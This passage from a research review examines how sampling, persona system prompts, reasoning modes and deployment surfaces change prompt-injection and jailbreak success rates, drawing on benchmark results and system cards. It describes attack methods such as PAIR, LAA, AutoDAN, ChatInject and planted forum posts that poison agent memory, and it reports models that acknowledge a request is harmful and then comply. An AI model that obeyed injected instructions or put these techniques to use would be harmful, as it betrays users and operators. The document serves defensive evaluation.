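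The rates rise much more slowly than they would if every request had the same chance of success. If Llama complied with each request 12% of the time, at least one of ten tries would succeed for 72% of requests, instead of the observed 31%. As in CAISI's agent tests, some inputs almost never work, so repeating them helps little.

Other inputs work within a few tries. Of Larsen's 3,504 pairs of a model and a request, 454 produced full compliance at least once in 20 responses. For half of these, the first success took an estimated average of two tries or fewer, which means the model complied at least about half the time.

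A person attempting a jailbreak can see each answer and ask again. Someone who injects an instruction by hiding it in a web page usually can't see what happens, but each assistant that reads the page is another attempt. If a thousand assistants read an instruction that works 1% of the time, it will hijack about ten of them. Greedy decoding would not necessarily prevent this, because users ask for different things, so the model reads the page in a different context each time. An attacker can also reword the instruction, which changes the scores.

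### Sampling several answers as a defence

A developer can also use repeated sampling to resist injection, most simply by sampling several answers and choosing the most common one. Majority voting makes the more likely response even more likely. If the model obeys an instruction 30% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will obey it only 16% of the time, but if the model obeys it 70% of the time, the majority will do so 84% of the time.

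A defence that can recognise a good answer needs only one among its samples. Even if the model obeys the embedded instruction 70% of the time, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five independent answers will ignore it. Liu and colleagues designed SecInfer to take advantage of this. It first samples five answers, each with a system prompt chosen at random from a set that asks the model to reason in different ways. The prompts vary because a strong injection can affect every sample drawn with the same prompt, so those answers aren't independent.

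SecInfer then selects an answer that fits the user's task. If the task has a fixed set of labels, it discards answers outside that set and takes the most common remaining answer. For free-text tasks, it groups answers with similar meanings and takes a typical one from each group. A second language model, given the user's request, chooses among these or rejects them all.

Liu and colleagues tested this on six tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that combined several handwritten techniques succeeded 54% to 87% of the time without a defence, depending on the task. Majority voting reduced this to between 34% and 45%, and SecInfer to 0%. Across all four models and seven attacks in the main test, no attack succeeded more than 2% of the time against SecInfer. A version of Llama fine-tuned to resist injection stopped the handwritten attack but failed 25% to 63% of the time against an attack optimised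 by an algorithm.

The defence also worked for agents, where it samples possible actions and carries out only the one it selects. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools, it reduced the attack success rate from 21% to 2%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 40% to 39%. These results are for the whole method and don't isolate the effect of random sampling. When Liu and colleagues removed parts of the sampling step, they found that it resisted attacks best with both varied prompts and random sampling.

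SecInfer took 0.612 seconds per input on one graphics processor, about seven times as long as the undefended model's 0.087 seconds. Spreading the samples over five processors reduced the time to 0.221 seconds. SecInfer also needs a capable model to select the answer. In one test, replacing Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B as the selector raised the attack success rate from 0% to 4% and lowered the score on the user's task from 0.64 to 0.45.

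As the earlier sentiment test showed, the selection step helps little when the attacker wants an answer that would also be valid for the user's task. An attacker can also try to spoil the answer instead of controlling it. Liu and colleagues tried six attacks designed with full knowledge of SecInfer, and none got the system to do the injected task more than 6% of the time, but two of them reduced scores on the user's tasks to between 0 and 0.12.

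## Persona and tone set by the system prompt

Operators often use the system prompt to give a model a persona, such as a cheerful shop assistant or a patient maths tutor. Most of these prompts don't mention safety, but they can change how often an attack succeeds as well as the model's style. Researchers have measured this effect on attacks mainly for jailbreaks, by changing only the system prompt and keeping the model's weights the same.

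### The same attacks under five personas

Park and colleagues ran the cleanest of these tests, in which an attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%. They prepared each attack against a model with no special system prompt. They then sent the identical attack to the same model under five personas, one for each of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The openness prompt, for example, describes someone with a vivid imagination and a passion for the arts.

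The 50 harmful requests came from AdvBench, a standard collection. Of the three attacks, PAIR uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request. LAA adds text to the request and adjusts that text using the probabilities that the target model gives to possible next tokens. AutoDAN starts from jailbreak prompts written by people and improves them with a genetic algorithm. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. On 100 sample responses, its verdicts matched those of human experts 92% of the time.

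The table gives each success rate with no persona, followed by the range across the five personas. One request is worth 2 percentage points.

| Model | PAIR | LAA | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4% (0–8%) | 2% (10–58%) | 16% (16–18%) |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% (0–14%) | 14% (6–38%) | 0% (0–10%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% (4–6%) | 88% (72–84%) | 0% (0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% (2–12%) | 90% (38–86%) | 54% (2–58%) |
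| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% (12–18%) | 92% (90–96%) | 86% (76–90%) |
| Mistral-7B | 16% (12–26%) | 98% (92–100%) | 8% (8–20%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 36% (26–40%) | 96% (94–98%) | 82% (82–86%) |

Personas greatly raised some of these rates and greatly lowered others. The conscientious persona caused the rise to 58% on Llama-2-7B, while the agreeable persona reduced AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%. All the models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the differences.

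In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one persona gave a higher success rate than the default. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it compares the highest of five rates with a single one. If all six prompts were equally likely to give the highest rate, and there were no ties, a persona would beat the default in 17.5 of the 21 combinations on average. In nine of the 18, the increase was only one or two requests. The size of the largest shifts is stronger evidence.

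The rise on Llama-2-7B also appeared when the test grew from 50 requests to the full AdvBench collection of 520. There, LAA succeeded 1.5% of the time by default and 53.9% with the conscientious persona. However, on two other collections, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, LAA never succeeded against this model under any persona. Those tests used a cruder judge that looks for refusal phrases, but it usually errs by counting failed attacks as successes, so it probably didn't miss many real ones. On MaliciousInstruct, LAA's success rate against Llama-2-13B still ranged from 7% to 50% across the personas, compared with 27% by default. The effect of a persona therefore also depends on what the attacker asks for.

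Without a jailbreak attack, the harmful requests failed every time, with or without a persona. The personas only weakened or strengthened the models' resistance to an attack.

An attacker doesn't need to know which persona the operator chose. Park and colleagues also prepared LAA with the persona already in place, but this gave no consistent advantage over preparing it without the persona. In about 80% of cases, the added text was identical either way.

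To summarise how much a model's resistance varies, they propose a State Sensitivity Indicator:

SSI(m, a) = 1 − 2 · Std(ASR(m, a, s)).

Std is the standard deviation of the success rates across the default and the five personas, with each rate written as a fraction. An indicator value of 1 means the persona makes no difference. (Larsen's Safety Stability Index has the same initials but measures variation between repeated answers.) Under LAA, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have similar default rates, 88% and 90%, but the indicator is 0.88 for Llama-3-8B and 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B. The indicator doesn't show whether personas raise or lower the success rate. Llama-2-7B has nearly the same value as Llama-3.1-8B, 0.60, although every persona made LAA more successful on Llama-2-7B and less successful on Llama-3.1-8B.

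### Why no persona is safe in itself

An earlier study, *The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (2024), found that models with more extraverted, intuitive or feeling personalities were easier to jailbreak. It suggested explanations from human psychology, such as extraverts' interest in interaction and feedback. An operator could avoid the risky traits if their effects were fixed.

Park and colleagues found instead that a persona's effect varied with the model and the attack. Their extraverted persona raised PAIR's success rate on Llama-2-13B from 0% to 14%, but lowered LAA's on Llama-3.1-8B from 90% to 38%. With the conscientious persona, LAA was very successful on Llama-2-7B, but AutoDAN's success rate on the same model was 16%, and LAA's on Llama-2-13B was 14%. A persona that looks safe with one model and attack may therefore be dangerous with another.

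With the model and attack fixed, the meaning of a persona does seem to affect how often the attack succeeds. Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each persona and tested them with LAA on Llama-2-13B. Openness had the highest average success rate, followed by neuroticism, extraversion, conscientiousness and agreeableness, the same order as with the original prompts. But the averages were 6 to 17 points higher than the original rates. The original agreeable persona had a success rate of 6%, well below the default of 14%, while its paraphrases averaged 18%, so testing only the original wording would have suggested that agreeableness made the model safer.

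Practical roles also have large effects. Park and colleagues took 15 role prompts from a public collection that people use to set up chatbots, and tested them with LAA on the two Llama-2 models. On the 13B model, they changed the success rate by between −10 and +50 percentage points. These are some of the results:

| Role in the system prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 14% |
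| Philosophy tutor | 24% | 64% |
| Creative writing coach | 86% | 48% |
| Executive assistant | 10% | 38% |
| Data analyst | 74% | 12% |
| Performance engineer | 20% | 4% |

All 15 roles made the smaller model easier to jailbreak, but only 11 did so for the larger one. The smaller model was easier to jailbreak as a data analyst than as a philosophy tutor. This undermines one possible explanation of the larger model's results, that philosophy invites open-ended discussion and engineering doesn't. Across the 15 roles, the two models' jailbreak success rates have almost no correlation (about −0.1), even though the models come from the same family.

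*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much more agreement between models. It tested 25 personas, each set by a system prompt of about 50 words, on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and two sizes of Qwen3.5, using about 380 harmful prompts from existing benchmarks. On average, the harmful prompts succeeded 17% to 32% of the time, depending on the model. The personas ranked in a similar order across models, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. A persona low in conscientiousness had among the highest success rates on every model, at 35% to 47%, and personas based on psychopathy and narcissism also had high rates.

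The two studies may disagree less than they seem. Li and colleagues included careless and manipulative characters, whose descriptions suggest they would help with something harmful. Park and colleagues used milder personas and delivered their requests through attacks already optimised against each model. A persona's meaning could matter most for plain requests, and less for attacks that depend on how one particular model reacts to odd text. The studies also used different judges, so their rates aren't comparable.

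### A direction related to refusal

Earlier work by Arditi and others found that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in the space of their internal activations. Park and colleagues looked for a similar direction that could predict when a jailbreak would work. They recorded the activations of Llama-2-13B at the last token of the input, just before it began to answer, for 50 LAA attacks under the default prompt and each of the five personas. They then trained a logistic regression on these 300 examples to predict success:

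P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Here h is the list of activations, and the regression learns w and b. The projection w · h measures how far the activations lie along the direction w. A larger projection means the jailbreak is more likely to work.

The regression separated successes from failures with an AUROC of about 0.97. Personas with a higher average projection had higher success rates, with a correlation of 0.94. This correlation adds less evidence than it appears to, because a predictor that works well on single requests will usually give higher averages to personas with more successes.

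Park and colleagues also tested the direction on 15 practical roles whose prompts they hadn't used to find it. The AUROC fell to 0.89 and the correlation to 0.61, so the projection accounted for a little over a third of the variation between roles. They acknowledge that the direction may partly reflect wording that the personality prompts share. They also don't claim that it causes refusals, since they didn't test the effect of changing the activations.

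Li and colleagues found directions in the models' activations that correspond to personality traits and pushed the activations along them, a method called activation steering. On Llama-3.1-8B, a system prompt describing a conscientious and agreeable persona gave a success rate of 3.8%, while steering towards the same two traits gave 81.8%. The direction for conscientiousness in this model points away from refusal, which would explain the high rate under steering but not the low rate under prompting. Prompting and steering also produced very different activations, so a trait's direction can't be used to predict how safe a prompt describing that trait will be. On Gemma and Qwen, steering was much less dangerous.

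Another possible explanation is that a persona moves the model away from the assistant character it learned in training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the average activations of three open models when they answered normally and when they played a wide range of characters. The difference between these averages gives a direction that measures how much a model resembles its default self. Steering a model away from the default made it more willing to take on other identities, and keeping its activations within a normal range reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks.

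However, distance from the default assistant can't explain all of Park and colleagues' results. Every persona they tried made LAA less successful on Llama-3.1-8B. In one of Lu and colleagues' models, "tutor" was among the roles most like the default, yet the philosophy tutor caused the largest rise on Llama-2-13B.

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that, at the start of a conversation, models with personas answered more harmful requests than models without them, but refused more harmless ones too. This is also hard to explain with a single setting for how readily the model refuses. The models with personas seem to have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On harmful requests, the difference from models without personas shrank as the conversation went on.

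### Newer models and planted text

Park and colleagues' models have 7 to 13 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. A more recent test suggests that a persona's influence still depends on the model. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) gave models a librarian persona and asked them to write code. Claude Opus failed to produce code in a fifth of cases, while the persona had practically no effect on GPT-5.5. This shows that a persona can act as a mild instruction even when it contains no command, although the test wasn't about security.

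It is unclear whether anyone has varied a model's persona and counted how often it obeys embedded instructions. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) varied the framing of the embedded text instead. The jailbreak results may not apply to embedded instructions, because a direction that predicts refusals might be unrelated to whether a model obeys a harmless embedded request.

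The closest evidence comes from tests of models reading deceptive emails. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) had 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decide whether to follow the links in 2,000 artificial emails, half of them phishing. Models given a security-first persona let through 7% of the phishing emails on average, compared with 55% when they were told to avoid delays. For GPT-4o mini, the rate ranged from under 1% to 97%. Models with the security persona also blocked 57% of the legitimate emails, compared with 26% when told to avoid delays.

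Litvak also tested the system prompt separately from the wording of the request that came with each email, making each either neutral or security-minded. These are the shares of phishing emails that two Gemini models caught:

| What was security-minded | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.1% | 52.8% |
| Only the request | 71.1% | 67.4% |
| Only the system prompt | 97.8% | 98.5% |
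| Both | 93.1% | 85.7% |

For Gemini 3 Flash, Litvak calculates an average effect of 32 points for the system prompt and 0.9 for the request. The 0.9 is misleading because it averages two opposite effects. The security-minded request raised detection by about 15 points under the neutral system prompt and lowered it by about 13 under the security-minded prompt. An operator who adds a safer persona therefore needs to test it with the actual task.

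These emails were written to deceive people and contained no commands to the model. The same is true of the forum posts in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026). The researchers gave five personas to OpenClaw agents, personal assistants that also read outside material in the background. All five ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 with the same tools. Each agent read a post recommending something false or unsafe, such as a software version with a known security flaw, and then answered a related question from its user. The post appeared to come from a moderator, and every comment supported it.

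| Persona | Misled without web search | Misled with web search available |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Cheerful | 58.3% | 52.8% |
| Curious | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Wise | 50.0% | 47.2% |
| Skeptical | 16.7% | 11.1% |

The skeptical agent stands out from the other four, which are fairly close together. Its persona included instructions to be cautious and question things, which is close to an ordinary defensive instruction, so the experiment shows little about whether tone alone matters. Giving the cheerful agent the same instruction to question what it reads would help separate the effect of tone from the effect of the instruction.

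Tone can also affect measurements of how often an agent follows embedded instructions. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, changed only the personality file of agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents' average post or comment ranged from 9 words for a reserved "Oracle" to 261 for an "Explainer". The study didn't test injection, but an agent that writes nine words has little room to carry out an embedded request visibly. If a tester counts only visible obedience, a terse persona could look more resistant than a talkative one even if both are equally easy to influence.

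## Reasoning switched on and off

Turning written reasoning on or off in a hybrid model such as Qwen3 changes only a few tokens of the chat template. This is a smaller change than giving a model a persona, which requires an operator to add sentences to the prompt.

### How the switch works

Those few tokens matter because the model's answer depends on any reasoning it has already written. If the input is x, the reasoning is r and the answer is y, then in thinking mode

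P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(y | x, r).

The sum covers every piece of reasoning r the model might write. In non-thinking mode r is always empty, because the template has already filled in an empty reasoning block. An embedded instruction in x can therefore affect the answer directly in both modes, but in thinking mode it can also affect the answer through the reasoning.

Users can also switch Qwen3's modes from inside the conversation. Olejnik, in *Prompt Injection and Mode Drift in Qwen3*, describes a short directive that turns reasoning off when included in a user's message. In a test of the 14-billion-parameter version, the model kept skipping its reasoning for several more turns, until the directive fell outside its context window. Someone who pastes in a document containing the directive might therefore change the mode without noticing. Olejnik recommends removing such directives from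 users' input and letting only the operator set the mode.

Testers can't make this comparison on models whose reasoning can't be turned off. For example, Anthropic doesn't let API customers disable thinking in Claude Fable 5.1.

### Two predictions

Reasoning could protect a model by letting it work out where a sentence came from. For the library notice, the model might write that the request for a poem is part of the text to translate. Hou and colleagues' work on image editing gives this some support, since a vision-language model detected more of the harmful pictures when it reasoned first.

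Reasoning could also make hijacking more likely to succeed, because an attack often requires the agent to complete several steps correctly, and a model that plans well is more likely to finish them. While reasoning, the model may also treat the embedded instruction as part of its task. Qwen3-8B often wrote that there was a risk but then took no defensive action, so noticing the problem isn't always enough.

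The formula shows how either prediction could come true. Suppose the model writes a poem 12% of the time without thinking. With thinking, it writes one 2% of the time if it correctly reasons that the request is part of the notice, and 90% if it mistakes the request for the user's.

| Reasoning gets the source right | Model writes a poem |
|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 6% |
| 80% of the time | 20% |

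Thinking halves the failure rate in the first row and raises it by about two-thirds in the second, although the reasoning is usually right in both.

An average can also hide changes in both directions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, asked Qwen3-8B trivia questions with thinking on and off. Thinking turned a wrong answer into a right one on 11.74% of the questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 7.50%. Accuracy therefore rose by about 4 points, while the outcome changed on about 19% of the questions. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. When the researchers read the reasoning behind the answers that had become wrong, they often found the model doubting and revising itself. The questions contained no embedded instructions, but similar self-doubt could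 presumably lead a model to abandon a correct first judgement about who wrote a sentence.

### Qwen-Flash as an agent

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, directly measured the effect of thinking on injection. They ran Qwen-Flash, a commercial Alibaba model, in the four settings of the AgentDojo benchmark, with thinking off and then on. One attack used plain language, and the other three imitated the formatting of a conversation. The table gives each success rate with thinking off, then with it on.

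| Attack | Workspace | Travel | Slack | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 12% → 16% | 27% → 44% | 47% → 71% | 33% → 66% |
| Single-Template | 40% → 53% | 77% → 86% | 90% → 85% | 58% → 80% |
| ChatInject | 28% → 33% | 29% → 69% | 24% → 82% | 42% → 81% |
| Phantom | 56% → 68% | 87% → 99% | 100% → 96% | 76% → 92% |

Thinking raised the success rate in 14 of the 16 comparisons. With the plain-language attack in banking, it nearly doubled the rate, from 33.33% to 65.97%. The two decreases were both in Slack, where the percentages are consistent with a total of 105 cases, so the decreases would be six cases and four cases. Decreases that small could be chance, and both rates already had little room to rise without thinking.

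Deng and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model better at carrying out complex injected tasks but not at detecting them. Greater skill can't be the whole explanation, though. In Slack, Phantom succeeded every time with thinking off, so the model could already complete the injected tasks without reasoning. ChatInject carried the same requests and succeeded 24% of the time with thinking off and 82% with it on. Thinking therefore seems to have made the model more likely to accept the injected instruction.

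As far as an outside customer can tell, the weights were the same in both modes. But this is only one fairly small model. The researchers left thinking off in their main experiments wherever they could, so their headline success rates may understate the rates for agents that reason.

Jailbreak tests on open weights point the same way. Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, tried four attacks on four sizes of Qwen3, using two collections of harmful requests. Thinking raised the success rate in 29 of 32 comparisons, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in two. Both falls involved the same attack on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. On Qwen3-8B, thinking raised the success rate of AutoDAN, the genetic-algorithm attack that Park and colleagues also used, from 23% to 40%. (The AutoDAN figures are almost identical for the two collections, so they may not be separate measurements.)

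Yang found that the models often wrote in their reasoning that a request was illegal or unethical, but then answered it anyway for "educational purposes". Qwen3-8B similarly noticed injections but failed to act on what it had noticed.

### Reasoning models compared with other models

An earlier study seems to disagree. Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, compared three reasoning models with three models that answer directly, using 35 tests. Attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time on the reasoning models and 45.53% of the time on the others. The small difference hides much larger ones between types of attack:

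| Type of attack | Tests | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated multi-step jailbreak | 1 | 31% | 63% |
| Text added to the end of a request | 1 | 8% | 30% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 38% | 42% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49% | 53% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67% | 58% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84% | 66% |
| Requests for malicious web code | 4 | 33% | 4% |

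The overall result depends on how many tests of each type the study included. If each of the seven types counts equally, the reasoning models do slightly worse, at 45.1% compared with 44.4%.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the Qwen-Flash results because each pair consists of two different models. One pair is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in coding and a general reasoning model of the same size. Another is Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 49-billion-parameter version from NVIDIA. Any gap within a pair could come from differences in size, specialisation or safety training rather than reasoning.

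The difference between the reasoning and non-reasoning models also varies from pair to pair. The automated jailbreak succeeded 3.7% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and 81.5% against the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but in the Llama pair it succeeded 48.1% of the time without reasoning and 25.9% with it, so reasoning does not have a fixed effect on this attack. On the prompt injection tests, the reasoning models in the Qwen and Llama pairs did 14 points better, and the DeepSeek models were about equal.

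Yang's study shows how misleading such pairs can be, because it includes both kinds of comparison. Among the Qwen3 models, where only the mode changed, the largest rise was 28 points. Yang also compared small DeepSeek reasoning models, which have no non-thinking mode, with ordinary models of similar size. One attack succeeded 6.5% of the time on the ordinary model and 92% on the reasoning model. That 85-point gap probably reflects differences in safety training as well as reasoning.

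### Paired results for Claude

Anthropic tests many of its models with and without thinking and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. The pairs below are injection success rates per attempt, measured without Anthropic's extra injection safeguards.

| Model | Task | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 17.8% | 20.0% |
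| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Computer use | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 0.43% | 0.39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser use | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding | 2.68% | 3.61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Coding | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Browser use | 0.93% | 1.01% |

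The first three rows come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's results and labels the two columns "extended" and "standard" thinking. "Standard" probably means thinking was off. VentureBeat also reports 17.8% for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking.

The rows for Opus 4.8, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, are the most informative. With thinking on, the attack success rate fell by more than half in coding but nearly doubled in browser use. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack also fell in coding, from 38 to 23 of 40, and rose in browser use, from 60 to 81 of 129. In computer use, the success rate rose slightly but the number of scenarios with a successful attack fell from nine to seven of 14, so thinking had no clear effect. These results show that thinking can make the same model safer in one test and less safe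 in another, but the task may not be the only reason, because the three tests also used different attacks and scoring.

The gaps are much smaller for the newer models, and some may be noise. The *System Card* for Opus 5 listed coding results of 0.56% with thinking and 0.41% without, and attacks succeeded in 13 and 8 of the 40 scenarios. In its later card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that Gray Swan, the security company that ran the test, had mistakenly left thinking on in the runs labelled "without thinking" for all the Claude 5 models, because the API's default had changed. Both Opus 5 results therefore came from a model that was allowed to reason, so the five-scenario difference between them gives an idea of how much noise to expect.

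The table above uses the corrected coding results. For Sonnet 5, attacks succeeded in seven scenarios with thinking and four without, a smaller gap than the error had produced. For Opus 5, they succeeded in 27 with thinking and 29 without. The corrected rate for Opus 5 with thinking is nearly five times the original, so something else about the test probably changed, and the old and new figures aren't comparable. The table omits the computer-use results for both models because they also came from Gray Swan's tool and may contain the same error. Anthropic developed the browser test itself.

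These results can't show how thinking affects models from other companies. Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that includes OpenAI and Google models, but it tested every model with thinking on. Measuring the effect on them would require running the same attacks at several levels of reasoning effort.

### What decides the direction

Whether reasoning makes an attack more or less successful seems to depend on the combination of model, attack and task, and in particular on what the model writes when it reasons about that combination. The attack alone doesn't determine the direction, because the same automated jailbreak worked far better on DeepSeek's reasoning model and worse on NVIDIA's. The model alone doesn't either, because the effect on Opus 4.8 reversed between coding and browser use.

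Yang tested this last point by changing how the reasoning began. The method adds text to the prompt that makes the model start its reasoning by checking whether the request is safe. These are the success rates of AutoDAN on the AdvBench requests:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking on, starting with a safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 82.9% | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91.9% | 98.1% | 73.0% |
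| Qwen3-4B | 49.2% | 70.8% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.9% | 40.2% | 0.0% |

Compared with answering directly, thinking made the three larger models less safe when they chose their own starting point and safer when they began with the check. The smallest model didn't benefit, perhaps because it couldn't judge the request or act on its own judgement. Similarly, in the résumé test where a model had to state whether it saw an injection attempt, this extra step helped only when the prompt didn't present the résumé as part of the operator's instructions.

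A safety check of this kind looks for harmful requests, so it might do nothing about a harmless embedded one. For the library notice, the reasoning would need to identify who wrote the request for a poem, not whether writing one is safe. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that Qwen-Flash doesn't reliably check a request's source unprompted.

Training can also leave a model behaving much the same with reasoning on or off. When users typed harmful requests directly, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview responded harmlessly 97.35% of the time with thinking and 98.33% without. For Opus 4.6 the rate was 99.27% in both modes, and for Sonnet 4.6 the modes differed by 0.02 percentage points. But thinking made all three models refuse fewer harmless requests. The harmful requests involved no injection and mostly no elaborate attack, which may be why the differences in harmless response rates are so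 much smaller than Yang's.

An operator choosing a mode therefore needs test results for the model and task they plan to use, covering several kinds of attack. The tester should run every input more than once in each mode and check the output or token count to confirm that the model reasoned only when it was supposed to. Recording when an agent starts an injected task, as well as when it finishes one, would also help to show whether reasoning has made the model easier to persuade, which would raise the number of tasks started, or only more competent, which would raise just the number finished.

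## One model as coder, browser and desktop agent

Suppose someone asks an agent to update the opening hours on the village library's website. The agent could find the French notice, with its request for a poem, in a file while editing the site's code, on a web page in a browser, or in a screenshot of a desktop where it controls the mouse and keyboard. Developers call each of these product settings a surface. Anthropic's system cards report injection tests of the same model on all three.

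In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports attack success rates of 9.26% in coding, 2.64% in a browser and 0.07% on a desktop. Seven months earlier, the Anthropic card for Opus 4.6 gave 0% in coding and 17.8% on a desktop. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with thinking on and without extra injection safeguards:

| Model | Coding | Desktop | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
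| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 17.8% | 0.29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 0.07% | 2.64% |

Each surface is the weakest for at least one model. (Fable 5.1's high coding rate is misleading, because another model gave most of the answers.)

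The three columns come from different tests. For coding and desktop use, Gray Swan runs an automated attacker called Shade, which improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Recent cards describe 40 coding scenarios and 14 desktop scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic's own browser test allows 10 attempts per scenario.

### The attacker can matter more than the surface

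Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 0% of the time in coding and 17.8% on a desktop, but most of that gap seems to come from a stronger attacker in the desktop test. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had reached 0% on that test with thinking on, so Anthropic had asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. Against the old one, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 0% of the time with thinking and 0.29% without. The card therefore doesn't support VentureBeat's description of the rise as the result of moving "that same attack" from coding to a desktop.

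Gray Swan later built a stronger attacker for coding too, training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The 40 scenarios stayed the same. These are the Anthropic results with thinking on:

| Model | Older coding attacker | Stronger coding attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |

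Changing the attacker multiplied the rate for Opus 5 by 34, a larger factor than between any two of its surfaces. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios it attacks, and a real attacker usually can't practise on the target. Even so, a rate near 0% in coding may only mean that the attacker was too weak.

The browser figures have a similar problem. The rate rose from 0.29% for Opus 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had replaced the test in between. The February version used 389 scenarios and automatically varied attacks, while the July version used 129 scenarios and attacks from professional testers. The hundredfold difference therefore combines the change in the model with the change in the test.

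### Evidence that the surface matters

Comparing two models on the same set of tests removes part of this problem. If the browser test were simply harder than the coding test, every model should do worse on it by a roughly similar factor. In Anthropic's July results, Mythos 5's success rate was 1.5 times Sonnet 5's in coding, about a third of it on a desktop, and 32 times it in a browser. General difficulty can't explain these differences.

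Either the two models handle the surfaces differently or the browser attacks happened to suit Mythos 5. The second is plausible because the attacks in the September browser test came from trials against Opus 4.7, an earlier model, and attacks developed on one model may work best on models that respond in similar ways.

Mythos 5 also shows that a model's resistance to prompt injection elsewhere can be a poor guide to its resistance in a browser. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best score so far on an external Gray Swan benchmark. On the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark in the July card, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.6% of the time, close to Opus 5's 2.0%. In the browser test, however, attacks succeeded eight times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 5. The IPI benchmark covers coding, desktop use and other tool use, but has no separate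 browser category.

That benchmark comes closest to a common test of different surfaces, since its attacks all come from Gray Swan's public competitions and attackers get the same number of attempts on each surface. In September, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time on a desktop, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. The scenarios and attacks still differ between surfaces, but the result suggests that the desktop is a weak point for this model. However, Shade's desktop attacks almost never worked on it.

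### What changes with the surface

Coding, desktop and browser agents differ in how material reaches the model. A coding agent usually receives an embedded instruction as text, in a file or in the output of a command. A desktop agent receives it as pixels, so it has to recognise the letters first, as an image editor does. A browser agent can take a screenshot or read the page's text, which can include text that is invisible to people and doesn't appear in a screenshot. Anthropic's browser test uses both routes and gives one combined rate, so it can't show which is safer.

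The surface also determines what an agent can do. A coding agent can run commands, while a browser agent may be able to send messages from the user's accounts. The IPI benchmark counts harmful actions that can't be undone, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making a payment. An agent without the tool needed for such an action will pass the test even if it accepts the instruction. An agent can also accept the instruction but click the wrong button, so a desktop agent that often misclicks would look resistant.

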